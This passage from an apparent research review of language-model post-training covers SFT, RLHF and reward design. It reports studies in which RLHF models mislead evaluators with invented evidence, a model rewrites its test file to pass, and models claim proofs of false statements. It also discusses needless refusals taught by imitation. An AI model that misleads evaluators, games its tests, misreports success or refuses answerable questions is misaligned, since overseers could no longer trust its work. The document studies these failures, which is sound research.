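In the earlier example, approaches C and E were equally correct, but the base model was 3 times as likely to produce C as E. The target makes C 9 times as likely as E if α equals β, and 27 times as likely if α is twice β. The familiarity bonus distorts the target most when the penalty for moving away from the base model is weak.

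This can hardly be the whole explanation, because the Tülu SFT model scored below the base model in every column of the table, and SFT uses no ratings (although the people who choose demonstrations may have similar tastes). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of models with public training data and intermediate versions, through three lines of further training, testing 13 models on 15 tasks. Two of the lines used the same sequence of SFT, DPO and RL on different data, and their models retained different amounts of variety, so the choice of data matters as well as the choice of method.

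Zhang and colleagues also offer a remedy that needs no training, which is to ask for several responses with their probabilities instead of asking for one response many times. Most of the benefit may come from asking for a list, since adding probabilities did not consistently help in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026). When GPT-4o was asked for all the answers to simple questions, a plain request reached 92.8 percent coverage within 100 answers, compared with 87.2 percent for a request that included probabilities. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the plain request reached 92.4 percent and the one with probabilities reached 93.8 percent.

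### How similar current models' responses are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that finished models give a narrow range of responses. Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and collected 50 responses to each from 25 models. A separate program turned each response into a list of numbers (an *embedding*) that reflects its content. Responses whose embeddings have a similarity near 1 are very alike. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success. Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause, but mention shared data and training on other models' output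 as possibilities.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated part of this work on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, asking for metaphors on 12 subjects. Responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, which agrees with the original finding, but Schaeffer and colleagues dispute what it means. Jiang and colleagues had used responses to unrelated requests as a baseline, and these have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. However, any two sensible responses to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original data, 61 percent of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8,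 even under a sampling method intended to increase variety. So some of the convergence is real, but much of the raw similarity comes from answering the same request.

They also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 responses, followed by a sculptor, a pickpocket, a weaver and a long list of rarer comparisons. Much of that list came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors per response. Among responses that gave only one metaphor, 85 percent used a river.

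People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that matched human writing perfectly would often do so too. To tell whether models use the comparison too often, somebody would have to collect metaphors from people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on a small scale and gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. *The One-Word Census* (2026) describes what may be the closest thing to a human baseline, a study by Wright and colleagues in which all 27 models tested gave a narrower range of claims than a web search.

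Rewording the prompt reduces some of the narrowness. The most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent when the model was asked for a metaphor in the voice of a poet known for startling imagery, or asked to avoid what other models would choose. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance.

Variety is also of little use if most of it is poor. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites recent work in which models trained on preferences did better than base models when judged on quality as well as diversity. A user who can easily sort good candidates from bad should value the base model's range more than one who reads only the first response.

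### Range without originality

A base model can produce varied output without producing anything new. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) devised small artificial tasks to measure originality. Some require a model to find a new connection in an abstract network of facts, as in making a pun or drawing an analogy. Others require it to construct a new pattern, as in devising a mathematics problem or designing a protein. They argue that next-token training is short-sighted on such tasks and leads to too much memorisation. Two kinds of model that learn to predict several tokens together produced more diverse and original output.

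The writer of a pun, for example, has to choose the double meaning before writing the first word. In ordinary pretraining, the model predicts each word from the true words before it, and late in the sentence those words often make the ending easy to predict. The model can therefore reduce its loss a great deal without learning how to find a double meaning.

Kalai and Vempala's work suggests the objection that a perfect next-token predictor would produce new puns as often as people do, because predicting tokens and predicting whole passages are mathematically the same objective. This applies to the best possible model, whereas Nagarajan and colleagues are concerned with the models that training produces. Kalai and Vempala also allow that the computational limits of real networks could make a difference.

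The result gives reason to doubt that a model's "ideas" are original, even when they look inventive. A model that had memorised five approaches to a problem, and used each in the right proportion, would look inventive to a user who knew only two of them. Its suggestions would still be candidates without sufficient grounds, but none would be original. The alternatives that did better also learn from unlabelled examples, so the problem seems to be predicting one token at a time rather than learning from unlabelled data. It is unclear how far this carries over from minimal tasks to models trained on trillions of tokens.

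### Answers that a base model already holds

The opposite problem for the pairing is that pretraining may supply more than ideas. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a project led from Anthropic, Wen, Ankner and colleagues tried to get correct verdicts from pretrained models without giving them any to learn from. The tasks included judging whether a claim is true, whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is right, and which of two responses is more helpful. When asked directly, the pretrained models often did no better than chance.

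The method, *Internal Coherence Maximization*, searches for a set of labels that fit together. Its score has two parts:

U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

D is the set of labelled examples. To compute P(D), the program takes each example in turn, shows the model all the others with their labels, and records the log-probability the model gives to the missing label. P(D) is the sum of these log-probabilities, so it is high when every label is easy to guess from the rest. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two solutions to the same problem as correct when their final answers differ. Without I(D), the search could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

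The search typically starts with eight randomly labelled examples. It then adds one example at a time, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and tries to repair any contradictions. For instance, if "5 + 5 = 8" is already labelled "true" when "5 + 5 = 10" comes up, the search can reverse the earlier label. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, which helps it escape bad early guesses. The pretrained model can then be fine-tuned on its own labels.

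The method worked as well as fine-tuning on the correct labels on the truth and mathematics tasks, and better than fine-tuning on human annotators' labels on helpfulness. The model identified which of two blog posts a man had written with 80 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent for five human annotators. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for a chatbot. The reward model scored 75.0 percent on a standard benchmark, compared with 72.2 percent for one trained on human labels.

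Wen and colleagues also designed a test that they expected the method to fail. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the method which of two poems was better. Its answers matched that person's preferences no better than guessing, because the pretrained model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The search recovers a concept that the model has already learned from text, and people still have to describe the task and define what counts as a contradiction. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), which offers a theory of why such methods work, calls the search unsupervised but the full training pipeline semi-supervised.

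Even with those qualifications, a verdict of "true" or "false" is an answer, and most of the information behind these verdicts came from unlabelled text. "Ideas" therefore fairly describes what an ordinary sample from a base model gives a reader, but not everything the model has learned. The verdicts' coherence does not guarantee that they are correct, because a set of popular misconceptions might be just as coherent. Wen and colleagues could tell that the labels were accurate because they had the correct ones to compare them with. On a question where nobody has the correct labels, a reader would have only the verdicts' coherence and the method's record on other tasks to go on.

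## Answers from imitating demonstrations

A base model given a question may answer it, list further questions, or remark that the question is important. Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that these are all valid continuations, since they all follow questions in ordinary text. SFT makes a direct reply the usual continuation.

The SFT loss doesn't measure correctness, so two models can have the same loss but very different accuracy. Suppose the demonstrated response to the question about 180 and 168 is "12", and two models each give it a probability of 0.6. The first model puts the other 0.4 on "The largest is 12", while the second puts it on "14". Both have a loss of −log 0.6, or about 0.51, but the first model is always right and the second is wrong 40% of the time. If the demonstrator had mistakenly written "14", training would have made "14" more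 probable.

The objection that SFT penalises correct rewordings didn't convince Goldberg, because supervised training works well in practice. He gave more weight to a point from learning theory. A demonstrator can mislead a learner by leaving out important examples, but a learner that proposes answers and is told which ones are wrong will eventually discover that it was misled. The argument he found decisive came from a talk by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman.

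### Why imitation might teach a model to make things up

Schulman used Star Wars as an example in a talk that the news site The Decoder reported in 2023. Suppose the fine-tuning data include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the example trains it to state facts it has learned. Suppose the data also include a question asking for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the pretraining text never gave that name. The demonstrated answer, "Solo", is correct, but it trains the model to give a name even when it hasn't learned the right one.

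With Goldberg's additions, the argument runs as follows:

1. After pretraining, a model knows some facts and not others.
2. Imitating an answer that the model knows teaches it to say what it knows.
3. Imitating an answer that it doesn't know teaches it to assert things without knowledge. Imitating "I don't know" when it does know teaches it to refuse needlessly.
4. The people who write demonstrations don't know what the model knows.
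5. So SFT on questions of fact teaches both bad habits to some extent.

Goldberg allows that the model might just memorise the one answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. The harm comes when it generalises from the example. He concludes that developers must use RL for such questions, and he counts any method with an external score as RL. Invented answers usually score badly, so over time the model should learn to answer from what it knows, or to abstain if the reward makes that worthwhile. Schulman gave SFT a larger role. He thought demonstrations could show a model how to express uncertainty, and RL could then teach it when to do so.

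An earlier version of the argument is more general and covers any difference between what the demonstrator and the model can tell. If h stands for what the demonstrator knew when writing response y to prompt x, a perfect imitator that cannot observe h has the distribution

p(y | x) = Σₕ p(h | x) p(y | x, h)

A model that samples from this distribution in effect guesses h and then writes as confidently as someone who had observed it. Suppose the demonstrators can answer 90 percent of the questions in some field and write "I don't know" to the rest, while the model can answer 60 percent. If the model's knowledge gaps are unrelated to theirs and it copies their rate of abstaining, it will guess on 36 percent of all questions (0.4 × 0.9) and refuse 6 percent that it could have answered (0.6 × 0.1). The same problem arises with skills. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrators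 would use a calculator as rarely as they did, even though it needs one more often.

Goldberg divides requests into three kinds, and the argument applies only to requests for facts that the model has to know already. The other two kinds are requests that supply a text to work from, such as summaries and translations, and creative requests, where the model is supposed to invent. Mathematics fits this division poorly. One reader of Goldberg's note proposed a separate kind for procedures such as addition, where fine-tuning might improve a method that the model learned imperfectly in pretraining. That seems right for the greatest common divisor of 180 and 168, which can be worked out, but a demonstration that gives only the answer "12" might still teach the model to guess if it can't do the calculation.

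Other readers thought the argument depended on how the fine-tuning works. They asked why, if training changes all the parameters, the model would not simply learn the name of the film, as it would have in pretraining. Another objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, SFT models made things up less often than both base models and models after RLHF. A later reply attributed the difference between SFT and RLHF to the largest model alone. How far these results count against Schulman depends on the requests in the test, since inventing a detail in a summary of a supplied text is a different failure from guessing at a fact.

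### Fine-tuning on facts that the model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the conjecture in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, which required finding out what a model knew. They asked PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, factual questions built from Wikidata, using ten different sets of four worked examples for each question. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct, which happened for 36 percent of the questions. When they asked where Benedict is located (the correct answer is Hubbard County), the model's guesses included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas.

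They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the training data. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When they stopped training at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing those facts from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its answers to other questions had become worse. A linear formula fitted the results well:

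accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the dataset that consists of known facts the model answers correctly in training, and u is the same share for unknown facts. If half of the dataset is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points, in line with the measured fall from 43.0 to 38.8 percent. Accuracy fell much further when every fact in the dataset was unknown. On test questions that the base model had consistently answered correctly, it fell from 95.6 percent at the best stopping point to 55.8 percent after 50 passes through the data.

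The model eventually learns the new facts, but it gets worse at answering questions about others. The harm also spread to kinds of questions absent from the training data, so learning where one place is could make the model wrong about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues read this as support for Schulman's account, in which the model picks up a habit of giving answers it has no basis for.

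They also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. That is about 36 percent of all questions right and 22 percent wrong, compared with 43 percent right and 57 percent wrong for the ordinary fine-tuned model. It made far fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so some of its refusals were probably needless.

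The result counts against Goldberg's claim that RL is necessary, because relabelling the data is purely supervised. His fourth premise describes a practical difficulty, and some developers could manage 170 answers per question for short facts. Gekhman and colleagues note that applying the method to long responses would require a way to compare them with a correct answer. They also used only one model.

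Later work has confirmed the effect but cast doubt on the explanation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect by training two Qwen models and a Llama model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The models learned the form of the answers within one or two passes through the training data. Their accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as they learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when the training data contained no unknown facts.

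A habit of guessing, a shortage of storage space, or interference between new facts and similar old ones could each explain this. To distinguish these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had city-like names, such as Bergadena, and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model had no prior knowledge of either kind, and it learned both completely. After it learned a million facts with city-like names, its accuracy on real facts it had already known fell by 39 points. With codes, accuracy never fell by more than 4 points, even at a million facts. Names that were part city and part code caused an intermediate drop.

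| Type of invented name (10,000 facts) | Similarity to real cities inside the base model | Fall in accuracy on known facts, points |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

A shortage of space should have made the codes about as harmful as the names, and so should a general habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues therefore favour interference. In their mathematical account, a model stores each fact as a link between a representation of the subject and an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also moves the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two representations. The probability of forgetting an old fact is then roughly

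F(m / (η √(S/d)))

F is a decreasing function, m is the margin by which the old answer beats the next-best answer, η is the learning rate and d is the number of dimensions in the representation. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. By this formula, a million new facts with an overlap of 0.1 do as much damage as 10,000 with an overlap of 1. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions should be worse, and the order in the table matches their prediction.

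This is good evidence about forgetting, but Schulman was at least as worried about questions whose answers the model never knew. Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy only on facts the model had known. Putting Milan in Greece is a different fault from inventing a location for a village the model has never come across. Some evidence supports Schulman on unknown questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuned models answered such questions with responses like those paired with unknown examples in their training data. So imitation probably does teach some guessing, but much of the damage to existing knowledge has another cause.

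Developers can also reduce interference by penalizing the model for moving away from a copy saved after one pass over known facts. The penalty is a KL divergence, as in RL, but averaged over the saved model's predictions. It cut the fall in accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all of the new facts. If developers want the form of the answers without any new facts, they can update only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. Accuracy on old facts then stayed at 93.1 percent, and the model learned only 1 percent of the new ones.

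The effect was smaller on realistic data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions with demonstrated responses. Accuracy on known facts was 82.0 percent before training, 79.5 percent after ordinary SFT and 85.2 percent after SFT with the penalty.

### Loss of variety

West and Potts found that an SFT model was more predictable than its base model in simple games. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) looked for the same effect in ordinary writing. They fine-tuned six models on Alpaca and measured *Self-BLEU*, which scores from 0 to 100 how much responses to the same prompt overlap in words and phrases. Lower scores mean more variety.

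For the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the overlap rose from 12.7 to 44.5 on short instructions and from 11.4 to 22.5 on stories. Quality, scored out of 5 by a language model, also rose, from 3.8 to 4.2 on short instructions and from 3.9 to 4.8 on stories. The other models also lost variety, except that Qwen-3 became slightly more varied on stories. Qwen-3 had already been through further training and tended to reason step by step even without an instruction. Some of the loss of variety is presumably welcome, since a base model that wanders off the subject will also have a low overlap score.

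Klypa and Cherednichenko blame two things: models neglect patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning data, and they forget some of what pretraining taught them. Their remedy, *TOFU*, changes the loss on each demonstrated token to

−g(p) β log p_β, where g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

Here p is the model's probability for the token. Raising every possible token's probability to the power 1/β, with β below 1, and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives p_β. This favours whichever token is already ahead. With β = 0.5, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become about 0.94 and 0.06. If the first token is the demonstrated one, its adjusted probability is already close to 1, so training pushes it up less than a third as strongly as usual. This leaves more probability on the alternatives learned in pretraining. The factor g, which training treats as a fixed weight, addresses the neglect of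 rare patterns. With γ = 2, g is about 0.03 for a token that the model already gives a probability of 0.9, and about 1.22 for one at 0.1.

With TOFU, the Mistral model scored 21.2 for overlap and 4.0 for quality on short instructions, and 12.7 and 4.6 on stories. TOFU restored most of the variety on stories but only part of it on short instructions. It also helped a Qwen mathematics model on the Minerva problem set. Given several attempts at each problem, the model solved 38.6 percent at least once, up from 30.9 percent with ordinary SFT. Its average success rate per attempt was slightly lower, at 14.7 percent compared with 15.1.

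### Does SFT generalise?

The most influential case against SFT comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then changed their rules for the test. In GeneralPoints, the model combines the numbers on four cards to make 24. The training prompt said that jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In V-IRL, the model follows instructions to navigate city streets. Its moves were compass directions in training, but "left" and "right" in the test. Each task had a text version and an image version. The table shows the percentage of GeneralPoints games solved and the percentage of V-IRL steps that were correct under the new rules.

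| Task | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The effects of SFT are large, especially on navigation. The gains from RL are modest, and a 15 percent success rate on a card game is weak evidence for the title's claim that RL generalizes. RL also needed SFT first to give the model a stable output format.

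In SFT, the model saw the same rule in every prompt, so ignoring the rule would not have raised its loss. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this caused the failure, which they reproduced on GeneralPoints and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They gave the models prompts with a new rule but scored the responses by the old one. Except for one Qwen model on GeneralPoints, the models did about as well as they had on the original task, so they could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the new rule.

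Varying the instructions during training solved this problem. In Sokoban, each training example used four random words for up, down, left and right and explained them in the prompt. The models then did well with commands they had never seen. Performance on the card game also improved when the training prompts gave the face cards many different values.

This does not explain why RL avoided the problem, since a reward under a single rule gives no credit for reading the rule either. A likely reason is that RL changes the model less. Lin and colleagues cite studies by Huan and colleagues and by Shenfeld and colleagues in which models stayed closer to their starting point under RL than under SFT. A model that could follow instructions before training would then be more likely to keep doing so under RL. If Kaplan and colleagues are right that forgetting increases with the learning rate, the results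 of these comparisons may also depend on the rate experimenters chose for each method.

Varied prompts were not enough for harder puzzles, such as card games with five cards or Sokoban on a larger grid, where models trained on answers without reasoning did badly. Demonstrations that included the reasoning helped considerably, and when they were combined with varied prompts, SFT matched or outperformed RL. But Lin and colleagues got this reasoning from a model they had first trained with RL on the same task, and they kept only the responses that reached a correct solution.

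The amount of data matters as well. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen models on mathematics problems and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. RL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on these tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did as well on mathematics but worse on the other tests. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in many subjects, the RL model scored 45.7 percent, while a model trained to imitate a larger Qwen model's solutions scored 1.1 percent. Random guessing would score higher, so the model probably failed because of the form of its answers, not a lack of knowledge.

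However, RL had produced eight attempts per problem, while SFT had used one. When Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many correct solutions as RL had found, about 39,000, most of the gap closed. They then added about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers to match RL's total, and SFT caught up. It is surprising that imitating wrong answers helped, but Hou and colleagues suggest that many of those attempts contain sound steps. The larger datasets also contained more of the rarer solution methods, which supports Klypa and Cherednichenko's concern about neglecting them. For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also traces the gap to the training data and proposes filtering that data to close it.

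The slogan is therefore a useful warning about narrow demonstrations (one fixed prompt, bare answers, or a single solution per problem), but it is wrong about the supervised loss itself. The best results for SFT still depended partly on RL. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, the mixture that beat RL took 90 percent of its solutions from a model that RL had already trained. SFT can evidently pass on a skill that generalises, but in these experiments much of that skill came from RL training against a check.

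## Answers and written proofs from reward

RL can use very different rewards. *Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2026), a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, describes the usual ones: which output people prefer for human feedback, whether the program passed its tests for code, and whether the proof succeeded for formal proofs. A model can become very good by one of these measures and still do badly by another.

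### Approval

RLHF rewards approval. People approve of correct answers more often than wrong ones, so training for approval should improve correctness up to a point. The formula for the RL target shows how it can then go wrong. Suppose that half of a base model's answers to some hard questions are correct, and raters approve 70 percent of these. Another 40 percent are wrong and plainly written, and raters approve 40 percent of them. The last 10 percent are wrong but persuasive, and raters approve 90 percent of them. If the reward for an answer is the approval rate of its group, the targets are:

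| | Base model | RL target, β = 0.2 | RL target, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 58% | 40% |
| Wrong but persuasive answers | 10% | 32% | 59% |
| Answers that raters approve | 60% | 73% | 81% |

Approval and correctness both rise when training uses the stronger penalty for moving away from the base model. Approval rises further under the weaker penalty, but fewer answers are correct than before training.

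Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one, during which they could write and run their own tests. The team ran the first task with two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies.

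| Task and reward | Rise in approval, points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Rise in approval of wrong outputs, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 24.1 |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 23.5 |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. An error rate of 58.5 percent on a choice between two answers is worse than guessing at random. After RLHF, the first model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance here.

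The models were small even by 2024 standards, and the evaluators had limited time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models or careful readers. Later evidence points the same way, though it concerns misleading language rather than wrong answers. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. On a benchmark of political neutrality, weasel words rose by about 9.8 percent, empty rhetoric by 6.1 percent, and unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) by about 4 percent each. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a related failure, uncritical agreement with the user, and gives conditions linking it to a bias in the reward and to the preference data behind that reward.

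### Passing tests

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a preference model for their programming run, so they gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Problems had 34 tests on average. They chose this rule because students in a pilot study had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average. The rule's results correlated with the students' judgments at 0.59, almost as closely as the students' judgments correlated with each other (0.63). Although the rule was exact, training with it also produced convincing but incorrect programs, because it covered so little of what makes a program correct.

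Even a full test suite doesn't score how a bug is fixed, which is why, in the bug-fixing experiment by Damani and colleagues, models trained with RL rewrote code wholesale, while those trained with SFT made small edits that often failed. They suggest that style is easier to imitate than correctness because a demonstration shows that an edit is small but only implies what makes it correct. This would also explain why rewarding only resemblance to human fixes did not raise accuracy. If the judge had learned what makes a fix correct, its scores would have worked as a test.

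A model may also be able to tamper with its tests. Damani and colleagues used an arithmetic game in which the model combines a few numbers to reach a target, such as making 56 from 2, 29 and 54 with (54/2) + 29. The model returns a solution file and a copy of the test file, which it is told to leave unchanged. The training reward comes from running the solution against whatever test file the model returned, and they measured true accuracy with a separate clean copy. They started with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on demonstrations from another model, a tenth of which showed cheating.

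With the test as its only reward, the model rewrote the test instead of doing the arithmetic. Cheating stayed above 96 percent at every strength of KL penalty tested. Even at the strongest setting, β = 0.01, the ideal target multiplies the odds of passing by e¹⁰⁰, so the penalty could hardly discourage any response that passed. Damani and colleagues add that a cheating response can reuse most of the tokens of an honest one and therefore stay close to the starting model. Their combined method multiplies the test reward by a second model's estimate of the probability that the response is a demonstration. This cut cheating to 1 percent and raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 percent, nearly matching a model trained on the clean test.

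The product works because cheating loses value as it becomes common. An ideal second model would give a type of response the probability

D = ρ / (ρ + π),

where ρ is its share of the demonstrations and π its share of the trained model's passing responses. If 90 percent of those responses cheat, a cheating response earns 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest correct one earns 0.9. Cheating did rise briefly in training before it fell. But the formula would favour cheating again once it became rarer than in the demonstrations, so it doesn't explain a rate as low as 1 percent. Damani and colleagues do not claim that the method will always prevent cheating, and it needs demonstrations that are mostly honest.

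### A matching final answer

In mathematics, the usual check compares the model's final answer with the known one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the conventional approach, with DeepSeek-R1 as the example. The model works through a problem at length and marks its final answer, typically by putting it in a box, so that a program can find and check it. The paper reports that rewards based on this check took models from poor results to near-perfect scores within a year on AIME and HMMT, two American high-school competitions that ask mainly for final answers.

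A problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) shows what the check can miss. It asks for all positive whole numbers k such that

[C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ] / (n + 1)

is a whole number for every positive whole number n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the expression is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is a whole number only if k is even. A model could guess from this that every even k works. The guess is correct, and a comparison of final answers would give it full reward. But most of the difficulty lies in proving that every even k works for every n, and the guess contains none of that proof.

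The same reward also encourages guessing, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. As Kalai and colleagues argue about tests that count only accuracy, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, says "I don't know" in seven and guesses correctly in one. The average reward is 1/8, so a policy-gradient update that subtracts this average gives the guess a weight of +7/8 and each "I don't know" a weight of −1/8. Training then makes "I don't know" less likely, even if the guess was pure luck.

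A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let a correct answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer earn −c. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns

p − c(1 − p)

on average. This is positive only if p exceeds c/(1 + c). The threshold is 0 without a penalty, 0.5 for c = 1 and 0.75 for c = 3. For a birthday that the model can only guess, p is 1/365, so any penalty above 1/364 makes abstaining the better choice. When the model is torn between two equally likely answers, c has to exceed 1.

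The rule also works for comparing finished models. Of the two models that Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned, the ordinary one (43 percent right, 57 percent wrong) scores higher if c is below about 0.2, and the one that learned to say "I don't know" (36 percent right, 22 percent wrong) scores higher if c is above that. No value of c is right for every use, since a wrong answer does more harm in medicine than in a pub quiz. The rule describes only the best policy for a given reward. To follow it, a model has to learn how likely its answers are to be right.

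### From final answers to full proofs

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested whether models that did well on final answers could also write proofs. They gave 11 reasoning models four attempts at each of the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. The graders, who had been on national olympiad teams or reached the last stage of team selection, scored each solution out of 7. The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025, averaged 12.6 out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. None of the other seven models averaged more than 2.0, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks.

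USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, so some of the gap must be due to difficulty rather than a lack of rigour. But difficulty doesn't explain why the models almost always claimed success. People who fail an olympiad problem generally know it, but the models admitted to having no rigorous solution in only two attempts, both by o3 on the second problem.

Some of the errors also seem to come from the reward. Many models put a final answer in a box when the problem asked only for a proof. On the problem about k, the model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the conditions, then boxed only 2. Petrov and colleagues attribute this boxing to the training method, which is plausible, although they did not compare models trained with and without it. Models also often checked small cases and asserted that the pattern continued, which is a good way to find a numerical answer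 but does not prove it.

Scores on this kind of problem have since risen sharply. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the MathArena project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, reports 98.2 percent for GPT-5.5 on the 2026 USAMO, after human review of the grades. It puts the best 2025 score at just under 5 percent, counting only models released before that year's contest. Petrov and colleagues include Gemini 2.5 Pro among those models, which would raise the best 2025 score to about 25 percent. The problems differ from year to year, but that can hardly explain so large a rise.

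Models' tendency to claim success has been more persistent. For a test called BrokenArXiv, the MathArena team altered statements from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or reports that it cannot prove it. Another model grades the responses, which is fairly reliable here because it only has to determine whether each response claims a proof.

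| Model | USAMO 2026 | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs, but when given false statements, it still claimed to prove them more than 60 percent of the time. One would expect this from training that never rewards admitting failure, but comparing finished models can't isolate the cause. When no one knows whether a conjecture is true, a model's claimed proof is much weaker evidence than its olympiad scores suggest.

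### A graded written proof

When checking the final answer isn't enough, developers can reward the proof itself, but then something has to grade it. Petrov and colleagues found that models in 2025 graded proofs poorly, even when given a marking scheme and a correct solution. The model o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points, while human graders gave them 0.9. o4-mini came closer to the human grades but favoured solutions from models made by OpenAI, its own developer.

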